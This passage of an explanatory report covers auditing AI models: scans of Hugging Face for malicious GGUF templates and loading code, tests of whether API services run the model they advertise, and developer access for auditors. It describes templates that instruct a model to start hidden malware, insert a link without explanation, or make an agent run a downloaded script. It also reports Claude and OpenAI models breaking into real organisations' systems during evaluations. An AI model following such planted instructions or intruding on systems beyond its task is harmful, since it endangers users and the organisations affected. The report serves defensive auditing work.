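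The auditor then removes duplicates by computing a hash of each template or code file and keeping one copy of each distinct text. Automatic rules search these copies for suspicious features, such as invisible characters or commands to the operating system. A person reviews the alerts, and the auditor reserves demanding tests, such as running a model on an isolated computer, for the cases that remain.

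As a hypothetical example, a million repositories might contain 200,000 templates, of which only 8,000 are distinct. If the rules flag 60 of those 8,000 and a reviewer dismisses 50, the auditor has to run only ten models. The reviewer matters because even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare.

An auditor can apply rules to a template's text or to its output. A project listed by Ecosyste.ms did both, searching GGUF templates for suspicious strings and running them in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop harmful code from reaching the rest of the computer. Running a template shows what it does with a test conversation, but misses any instructions that the conversation doesn't trigger. Reading the text covers every branch, but the auditor has to work out what each branch would do.

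### Scans of loading code

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced MalHug, an early large-scale scanner. MalHug extracted code from model files and from the scripts that load data sets, then followed the flow of data through that code. It could therefore flag a script that reads saved passwords and sends them to an unknown server, even though reading a file isn't suspicious by itself. It also searched for known malicious patterns. Earlier scanners mostly looked for particular libraries and function calls, which harmless code may also use and an attacker can disguise.

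Researchers ran MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. The scan covered more than 705,000 models and 176,000 data sets, and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious data set scripts. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. MalHug concentrated on pickle-type files and one Keras format, and the researchers classed GGUF as safe from code injection, so the count of 91 leaves out models that attack through GGUF templates.

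Some models need their own loading code because standard libraries don't yet support their design. A user who allows this code to run gives it the same access to the computer as any other program. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied such code on Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They selected repositories by tags and file names, except on OpenMMLab, where they included all of them. This gave them about 45,000 repositories with custom code.

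Repositories often contain old scripts that never run, and counting faults in them would exaggerate the danger. Siddiq and colleagues therefore started from the files that a library opens first and traced which other code could run while the model loads. They checked this code for security weaknesses with three programs and for signs of malware with a fourth, YARA.

The study concludes that unsafe default settings are widespread and that platforms differ in how well they enforce security. But a weakness isn't necessarily an attack, since a careless but honest programmer might choose MD5, an outdated hash function that the researchers give as one example. The scanning programs also probably wouldn't detect the faulty lines of code that Kim and colleagues found in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, because adding up the wrong numbers doesn't threaten the user's computer. An auditor who already knows about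 such an error could search custom loading code for copies of it.

### Canary's 24 templates

*Canary* scans GGUF templates without running them. It converts each template into a tree of its commands and conditions, then looks for dangerous constructs, such as an instruction that the template adds only when the user mentions a particular subject. Its developer reports scanning 185,000 models with more than 130,000 templates and finding 24 malicious ones.

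Twenty of the 24 try to run code on the user's computer. Whether they succeed depends on the program that loads them. According to the security firm JFrog, this kind of attack doesn't work in Ollama or in llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 or later. The other four run no code but change the model's output under certain conditions. One inserts a link into the conversation and tells the model not to mention why.

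The developer also claims zero false positives, yet describes the findings as "review prompts, not verdicts". To support the claim, the developer would have to state what counts as malicious, who reviewed the templates, and whether the reviewers had any evidence beyond the alert itself. If "malicious" means that a template contains a forbidden construct, a correctly written rule can't produce a false positive. If it means that someone intended harm, the reviewer also has to consider whether the upload was a demonstration. The template with the hidden link, for example, came from a repository with "test" in its name.

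Even if a careful review found all 24 alerts correct, and the alerts were independent, up to 12% of similar alerts could still be false, at 95% confidence. The review also couldn't show how many malicious templates *Canary* missed. To measure that, the developer would need to test it on templates known to be malicious.

### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all with GGUF files. By the next day, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads. The headline of Düzgün's report calls these victims, but the report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

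The scan covered every repository but did not examine every model in the same depth. It parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Those templates came from at most 17% of the repositories. The check for extra data after the last tensor applies only to GGUF files, which 7% of the repositories had. A clean result therefore means very little for a repository with neither a template nor a GGUF file.

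Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had uploaded the five models. Mir2k published two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. Their templates contained instructions for the model to begin each answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. timdedid published three models with templates designed to make an AI agent download and run a script. Loading the model was not enough to infect a computer in either case.

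A scan's results apply only to the file versions it read, so the auditor has to repeat the scan when the files change. Mir2k uploaded its files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November. A scan on 25 November that read only templates would have passed both models, although a check of the file length would have exposed the extra data.

Düzgün also demonstrated two other hiding places in GGUF files in the laboratory, and cites earlier work in which researchers hid malware in the weights. A scan limited to templates and trailing data would miss malware in the weights, so more malicious repositories may exist than the five found.

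### One copied fault or many

Template hashes help an auditor tell one copied fault from many separate ones. Suppose a scan flags 400 repositories, of which 390 have exactly the same template and the other ten each have a different one. There are at most 11 different faulty templates, and the 390 copies probably have a common source. If all 390 descend from Alder-Law, the auditor should look there first. If they have unrelated base models but the same publisher converted them, the cause is more likely the publisher's conversion script.

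The three timdedid models were identical byte for byte, so Düzgün's five repositories contained only three different models, from two campaigns. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a separate case from May 2026, in which attackers copied the description of an OpenAI model and added a loading script that installed malware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that six more repositories used the same loader. An auditor could count these as seven infected repositories if the aim is to warn users, or as one attack if the aim is to find the cause.

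Exact hashes can also split one fault into several groups if the copies differ slightly. Mir2k replaced its templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart, so hashes taken before and after the second change would make one fault look like two. Comparing the templates' commands and conditions instead of their exact text would match such copies more reliably.

The same grouping works for accidental faults, which are closer to the conversion flaw in the Alder family. The program *ggufdoctor* checks one GGUF file at a time for missing or broken templates, special tokens absent from the vocabulary, and prompts that differ from those of the original model. An auditor who ran it on many files could group the results by converter.

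### Why the counts are not comparable rates

The number of findings per model can't be compared across these scans, because they looked for different things. MalHug found one malicious model in about 7,700 and *Canary* flagged one in about 7,700, but the agreement is a coincidence. MalHug looked mainly for harmful code in pickle-type files in 2024, while *Canary* looked for dangerous constructs in GGUF templates.

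The security firm Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of models, more than 8,000 times the share Düzgün found. Most of this gap is probably because Protect AI counted suspicious features, while Düzgün counted confirmed attacks. Protect AI's total is also larger than the number of public repositories Düzgün counted six months later, so it may include deleted models or several versions of the same one.

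| Scan | What it examined | Size | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, by Zhao and colleagues | Code in certain model files and data set scripts | Over 705,000 models and 176,000 data sets | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Code that can run while a model loads | About 45,000 repositories on five platforms | Security weaknesses and signs of malware |
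| *Canary* | GGUF templates and file structure | 185,000 models, over 130,000 templates | 24 templates with dangerous constructs |
| Protect AI, reported by The Next Web | Models scanned for Hugging Face | Over 4 million models | About 352,000 issues in 51,700 models |
| Düzgün | Chat templates and GGUF structure | 3,273,389 repositories, 572,184 templates | 5 malicious repositories |

*Canary* and Düzgün examined similar files, but their counts differ almost fivefold. Hugging Face may have removed some malicious models between the scans, or the two may have used different rules or treated demonstrations differently.

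Attackers can also lower the apparent rate of malicious models by creating empty repositories, which increase the denominator without making anyone safer. Mir2k created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected developers to release. In another campaign, JFrog found at least 201 model repositories, some with fake pages and others completely empty, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026).

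### What happens after removal

Scans protect users only if someone acts on the results. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a malicious model that Hugging Face had already flagged as unsafe but that anyone could still download. Hugging Face had disabled Düzgün's five repositories by 29 November, after their downloads had risen to 2,807.

Disabling a repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't delete copies elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama's public library still offered one of the timdedid models on 29 November, and that it had been downloaded 173 times. The model file's hash matched one that Düzgün had published, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it.

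Organisations can search their own computers, caches and internal repositories for the same hashes, even in renamed files. A match is nearly conclusive, but finding none doesn't rule out an altered copy, which would have a different hash. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template containing the instruction to start it, so their copy would look safe to anyone who checked only the template.

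A virus scanner may not help either. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can check a file's template and trailing data. It can also rebuild the file without the hidden program, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises users to inspect its code and run it in isolation.

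Rebuilding a file doesn't undo what the program has already done. If the program ran, KIberblick recommends disconnecting the computer, preserving evidence, reinstalling the system and changing passwords from a clean device. New models made from an infected file need checking too. A conversion tool that copies only the tensors and settings would omit the hidden program, but it could still copy the malicious template into the new file.

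## Comparing outputs when the weights are withheld

An outside auditor can't scan a closed model's files, but black-box access is enough to test for a defect with a known symptom, see whether two models make the same mistakes, or check whether an online service is running the model it advertises.

The simplest method is to test for a known symptom. Suppose a company sells a medical assistant that may descend from Alder, a model trained on data in which doses such as 0.5 mg appeared as 5 mg. The auditor asks about 100 drugs with doses between 0.1 and 0.9 mg and 100 drugs with whole-number doses. If the assistant gives ten times the right dose for 30 of the small doses and none of the whole-number doses, it very probably has Alder's flaw or one like it, since ignorance about drugs would cause errors of many sizes in both groups. If all the answers are right, the model could still have the flaw,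 because the assistant may be looking up doses in a drug database.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can start by comparing the mistakes of different models.

### Agreement between models that are both wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To remove this effect, the auditor considers only the questions that both models got wrong and calculates how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, if each model picked at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree one third of the time.

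Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more agreement than that. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

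They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement. For Helm, their equation gives these predictions:

| Pair of models | Predicted agreement on joint errors |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different companies | 74% |
| Both one standard deviation below average accuracy, different companies | 52% |

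On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the provider. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a provider added 6.6 percentage points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. Part of the architecture effect may come from shared ancestry, because a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's architecture. The regressions explain 61% of the variation between pairs of models on Helm and 34% on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

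Single pairs can be more informative than these averages. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 Helm questions that both got wrong, so they differed on about four. Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two models. An auditor would want to examine this pair first.

Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to grade another. When the researchers graded with a model's answers instead of the official ones, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

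### Tempting wrong answers

One third is the right baseline only if all three wrong options are equally attractive. If models that err choose them with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, two unrelated models agree with probability

*q*₁² + *q*₂² + *q*₃².

If 80% of wrong answers fall on one tempting option and 10% on each of the other two, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). That is more than the 60% average for pairs of models on Helm. Assuming that the wrong options are equally attractive gives a baseline of one third, which is the lowest possible value, so any error in that assumption makes the baseline too low. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share a defect.

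Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated a separate baseline for each pair from the wrong answers of the other models. Their measure is the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If the models err at rates *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*, and two wrong answers from other models match with average probability *h*, the expected value is

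*E* = *h* × *pᵢpⱼ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ* − *pᵢpⱼ*).

To correct the agreement, they subtract *E* from the observed share *A* and divide by the largest possible difference, which gives (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*). If both models err 40% of the time, *h* is 0.6 and *A* is 0.24, then *E* is 0.15 and the corrected agreement is 0.11. If *h* were one third, the corrected agreement would be 0.17.

This correction can hide defects that all the compared models share. If every model had trained on the same faulty text, the defect would raise the baseline too, and the correction would remove much of the evidence for it. The method is better at finding pairs of models that have more in common than models generally do.

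Tieman and Markou wanted to predict such pairs without comparing their errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

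Two texts that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together have a distance of (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared no patterns, they would need 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Texts can also seem close because they use the same characters equally often, so the researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled texts and removed the part of the distance that they could predict from those. They treat the remainder as a sign of how differently the two models generate text.

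Pairs of models with a larger remainder tended to share fewer errors. After controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 across ten tests (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on every test, but the intervals for individual tests excluded zero on only four. This average accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks left after these controls. The remainder could help an auditor choose which closed models to compare first, but it doesn't identify what two models have in common.

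### Forecasts that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model estimated probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of models.

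Some of the outcomes might have appeared in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three models had been correct and extremely confident. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

However, the formula for the error produces a high correlation by itself, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Two people who answered close to 50% on every question would both have errors near −0.5 for events that happened and near 0.5 for the rest. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, though neither knew anything. More generally, if two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, their errors correlate at

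*v* / (*v* + *u*),

where *v* is the variance of the outcomes and *u* the variance of each set of forecasts. If half the events happened, *v* is 0.25. Forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation is 0.86.

This means zero is the wrong baseline for Spiro's correlations, though it isn't an estimate for his models, because real forecasts are related to outcomes. He compares his correlations with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but his source is from 2014 and can't have used the same questions. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which removes the effect of the common outcome. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but his study doesn't separate them.

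### Explanations other than a shared defect

Even if two models agree more than a good baseline predicts, the auditor has to consider several explanations.

| Explanation | What it would look like | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | Two models agree far more with each other than with the rest | Test for descent |
| Common data | Models from different companies repeat the same odd mistake | Search public text for the mistake |
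| Hard question with a tempting answer | Most models choose the same wrong option, and so do many people | Replace the tempting option or reword the question |
| Faulty test | The most accurate models agree on the "wrong" answer | Ask a specialist to solve the question without seeing the official answer |

Shared ancestry is the easiest explanation to check from outside, because the output test described earlier can show that two models are related. A model's pattern of jailbreak failures can also point to a particular pretraining run. Common data is harder to establish when developers don't publish what they used. If models share an odd, specific mistake that also appears in a public document, that is good evidence of common data, though one model may have picked up the mistake from another model's answers.

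A few wrong official answers can make unrelated models look related. Suppose 2% of the questions on a four-option test have the wrong option marked as correct, and two models err independently, choosing evenly among the wrong options. If each gives the true answer 50% of the time, they agree on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, almost the same as chance. If each gives the true answer 95% of the time, they agree on 87%, because both gave the true answer to most of those questions. Wrong official answers could therefore explain part of the greater agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found among accurate models, though how much depends on how many there are.

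### A test that rejected correct answers

*SCICODE-VERIFIED* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) documented a severe case of a faulty test. In SciCode, models write programs for scientific research problems, each divided into steps. The strongest models of 2026 had all scored close to 60% on the steps, which looked like a common limit on their ability.

Specialists checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the test to reject correct solutions. In one problem, for example, two sign conventions were equally valid and the question didn't say which to use, but the test accepted only one. A model solves a main problem only if it passes every step, so a single defective step can fail the whole problem. The researchers dropped one problem that had no unique answer, corrected the rest and tested twelve models on both versions:

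| | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Main problems solved | 9–27% | 69–92% |

Some of the gain could come from clearer instructions rather than fairer grading, since many corrections added a missing specification. But failing to guess an unstated convention shouldn't count against a model. For four models, Hu and colleagues traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction. Most scores come from a single run, so small differences between models are unreliable.

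Recognising 150 of the 192 defects required specialist knowledge, so an auditor who only proofreads a test will miss most faults of this kind. The grading software can also cause shared failures. Between 7 and 9 of each model's 287 steps failed only because of the installed version of a numerical library, and they were nearly the same steps for every model. This would look like a defect shared by the models to an auditor who saw only the scores.

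### Is this the advertised model?

Many companies offer the same open-weight model through their own online services. A company might compress the model to save money, alter it or replace it, and its customers see only the answers. An auditor can run the original public weights and compare the answers with those from the company's service.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two collections of data could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference model and the service several times each, using the same settings. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers. The auditor therefore checks whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from one source do among themselves.

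The test compares two answers to the same prompt position by position. If *k* is the share of positions at which they have the same token, the statistic is

*M* = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the service − 2 × average *k* between them.

Suppose the reference model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat slept", while the service answers "a dog sat" and "a dog slept". The two answers from each source match at two of three positions, so the average within each source is 2/3. Of the four comparisons between sources, two match at one position and two at none, for an average of 1/6. *M* is then 2/3 + 2/3 − 2/6 = 1. If the sources were the same, *M* would be close to zero. To decide whether a value is too large, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model and calculates *M* for each pair of sets, which shows how much *M* varies by chance.

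In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The test readily detected four-bit and eight-bit compression and hidden watermarks, but was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights. It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code by examining the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the change.

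Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Llama models in the summer of 2024. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 16-bit and 32-bit versions, and 11 failed. All of Perplexity's services failed on every set of prompts. The outputs of its Llama-3 8B were about as far from the reference as those of a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed.

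These results describe services that have probably changed since. They also don't show why a service failed. A wrong setting, compression and a deliberate substitution can all change the answers, and the changed answers aren't necessarily worse.

### Later tests and honest differences

Sending one prompt ten times is expensive, and a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern and use the real model for those requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses both problems by taking only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates about 100 answers from the reference model, scores these and the service's answer by the probability the reference model assigns to their tokens, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so service answers that keep ranking near one end suggest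 that the models differ.

But honest providers also use different settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (October 2026) examined what happens when a test has to tolerate every setting an honest provider might reasonably choose. They simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, neither the rank test nor Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution in the main comparisons. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, and their version of Gao and colleagues' test used only two answers per prompt, but that test also failed in a separate check with ten.

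Their own method looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. For each token, it calculates the surprisal *s*, which is −ln of the token's probability, and subtracts the value *H* that the model would produce on average at that point. If *σ*² is the variance of the surprisal, the score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²).

For an answer of 30 tokens, each with a variance of 1 and a surprisal 0.6 above average, *z* is 18/5.5, or about 3.3. The method first finds the temperature that centres the answers' scores on zero, which removes most of the effect of settings an honest service might use. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one experiment, it flagged a service if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3.

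The method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In 13 of 16 experiments, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time when another model wrote 10% of the answers. In one of the other three, it almost never detected an older Qwen model, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers. On short answers, it rarely flagged services that used four-bit weights, so a service that passes may still be using compressed weights. It also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

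An auditor can run a stricter test if the provider shares the random seed used to generate an answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the seed leaves very little variation in the tokens the reference model can produce, so the auditor can check the tokens themselves instead of comparing distributions.

All these tests need a reference, which for a closed model can be the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used official services this way to check unofficial ones that claimed to offer commercial models. In Gao and colleagues' test, one unofficial service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

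### Detecting a change in a closed model

An auditor can also compare a service's answers with those it gave earlier. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the two most probable tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally chooses its most probable token every time, but when two are almost tied, rounding and other small variations can lead it to choose either one. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two tokens.

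The method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts, then later collects three new answers to each and compares them with the recorded ones. One prompt would not be enough, because when two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases.

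Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model, which its public log confirmed. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.52 a year on average. The method doesn't work if a service hides the first tokens the model generates, as some do with models that reason before answering. It also can't tell whether a change was in the weights, the system prompt or the hardware.

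### Serving faults that look like model defects

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three deployment faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Symptom | Models affected | What an outsider might suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Poorer answers | Sonnet 4 | A weaker model, or damage from fine-tuning |
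| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Bad training data or under-trained tokens |
| Compiler error in the step that picks likely tokens | The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Damage from compression |

The wrong setting and the compiler error each caused, or may have caused, symptoms in more than one model. An auditor comparing outputs could easily have reported a shared defect in Claude's training, though retraining would not have fixed either fault.

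The faults were also hard to reproduce. With the compiler error, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. An auditor sending 200 independent requests would have had a 20% chance of missing it. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests, but even then some users saw far more errors than others, because after one misrouted request, a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Two hundred requests from one account can therefore provide much less information than 200 independent ones.

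To separate a serving fault from a defect in the model, an auditor can repeat the same prompts on different days, from different accounts and on different platforms. If a symptom appears on one platform but not on another that runs the same model, the cause is probably a serving fault. For example, the wrong setting didn't affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

### Hidden triggers, silent updates and unknown causes

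If one ordinary prompt in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a test with 200 prompts has a 0.02% chance of including it. Comparing a service's outputs with a reference model's doesn't help detect a backdoor that both share.

If a provider updates a model during an audit, the results can also mix two models. Over little more than three weeks, Chauvin and colleagues saw lasting changes in 15% of the services they monitored, though they had chosen inexpensive services that suited their method. An auditor can run the group's test before and after the main audit, and repeat the audit if the result changes. This could still miss an update that reached only a small share of requests.

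The cause of a shared error is usually the hardest thing to establish. Suppose the medical assistant gives ten times the right dose, as Alder does. Its developer may have started from Alder's weights, trained it on the same damaged tables, or trained it on Alder's answers. A test for descent could support the first explanation, but a negative result would leave the other two, which both predict the same wrong doses. The developer would need to correct the tables in the second case and remove Alder's answers from the training data in the third. The auditor would need the developer's training records to tell these two cases apart.

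## Inspecting private models with the developer's or the law's permission

To find out whether a medical assistant got its wrong doses from damaged tables or from Alder's answers, an auditor needs records that only the assistant's developer has. Some developers grant access to them, and some laws can compel it, but the auditor first has to know which models exist.

### The missing list of models

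An auditor can sample public models from a repository's list, but nobody outside a company can compile such a list of its private models, which include checkpoints saved during training, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, research models and retired products. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evidence covered three recent models and one from 2022 that Anthropic had never released. METR knew them only by codenames that differ from Anthropic's internal ones.

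Leaving out private models can change a conclusion. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but was otherwise no faster than before. With the internal models included, METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

The same problem affects a search for defects. Suppose Alder's developer has 60 private models, and 20 of them give wrong doses because the developer trained them before fixing the script that dropped decimal points. If the developer picks ten newer models for the audit, perhaps only because they are the easiest to run, all ten pass. If the auditor instead draws ten at random from a full list, the chance of missing all 20 faulty models is about 1%.

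For an audit of shared defects, the inventory needs these entries for every model:

| Entry | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Internal and public names, with hashes of all files | Recognising one model under two names |
| Parent models, and any models whose outputs it trained on | Grouping models by descent and finding traits passed on through generated data |
| Versions of the data, tokenizer, training code and conversion tools | Finding common causes among models that share no weights |
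| Dates, and whether the weights still exist | Separating models made before a repair from those made after it |
| Where the model runs, with which system prompt, compression and filters | Separating defects in the model from serving faults |
| Past tests, including failed ones, and known incidents | Choosing what to test and spotting selective reporting |

The developer's inventory should include retired and deleted models, because their descendants may still be in use. The developer can replace customers' names with codes. It should give the auditor a hash of the whole inventory before the auditor draws a sample, so that the auditor can detect any later change.

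An auditor can check the company's inventory of models against records that the company keeps for other reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading developers, includes compute accounting, the record of how a company uses its processors, among the information auditors should receive. If the auditor picks 100 training jobs at random from these accounts and finds every resulting model in the inventory, the auditor can be 95% confident that the inventory covers at least 97% of the training jobs in the accounts. A model that a customer fine-tuned elsewhere would not appear in the accounts.

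### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its answers. With access to the model's weights and activations, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, look for the part of the model that causes them, and fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts don't. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the developer's data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor looking for shared defects needs outside-the-box access at least as much as access to the weights, because the weights of two models can't show whether both were trained on the same faulty data.

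*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box access gives concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice, and it works the same way whatever the model's design, which helps auditors compare developers. They can put the same 200 questions about doses to any model, while most weight-based detectors need new calibration for each base model. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

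*Frontier AI Auditing* says that how much access an auditor needs depends on how sure the auditor has to be. Greater assurance will probably require output probabilities, weights, activations or permission to modify the model. It also warns that deeper access could expose valuable or dangerous assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. A developer can limit that risk in several ways that let the auditor run tests without taking anything away.

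| Form of access | Tests it permits | Who can repeat them | What everyone else has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own audit | Any, including retraining | The developer's staff | The developer's choice of models, tests and results |
| Evaluators on site | Those in the agreement, often a study of logs and interviews with staff | Other evaluators whom the developer admits | The evaluators, and the completeness of what they received |
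| Supervised remote queries | Prompts, and possibly approved programs that inspect weights | Anyone with permission, while the model is available | That the right model answered |
| Secure hardware | Any program that both sides approve | Anyone allowed to run the program on the same files | The chip's maker, and whoever guards the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | So far, a check of which model produced an answer | Anyone can check the proof | The checking program, and that the fingerprint belongs to the right model |

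### The developer's own audit and visits by outsiders

A developer's own auditors can in principle run every test, but they may not have full access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that giving more staff access to weights or training systems creates security risks. Below a certain level of access, internal auditors can offer only limited assurance. Auditors who see a company's policies but not its operations can judge what it intends to do but not whether it succeeds.

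Anthropic's search of its own test records shows that an internal audit can cover many test runs and still miss incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts and found a fourth incident among them.

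The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other case as severe. An outside group's request had exposed the gap in the first search, but such a group would struggle to get access to that many transcripts itself.

Agreements differ in what outside reviewers may see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. In the 11-week study, METR saw far more evidence but could publish much less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

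Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to speed up. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the parts they can't see.

### Remote tests and secure hardware

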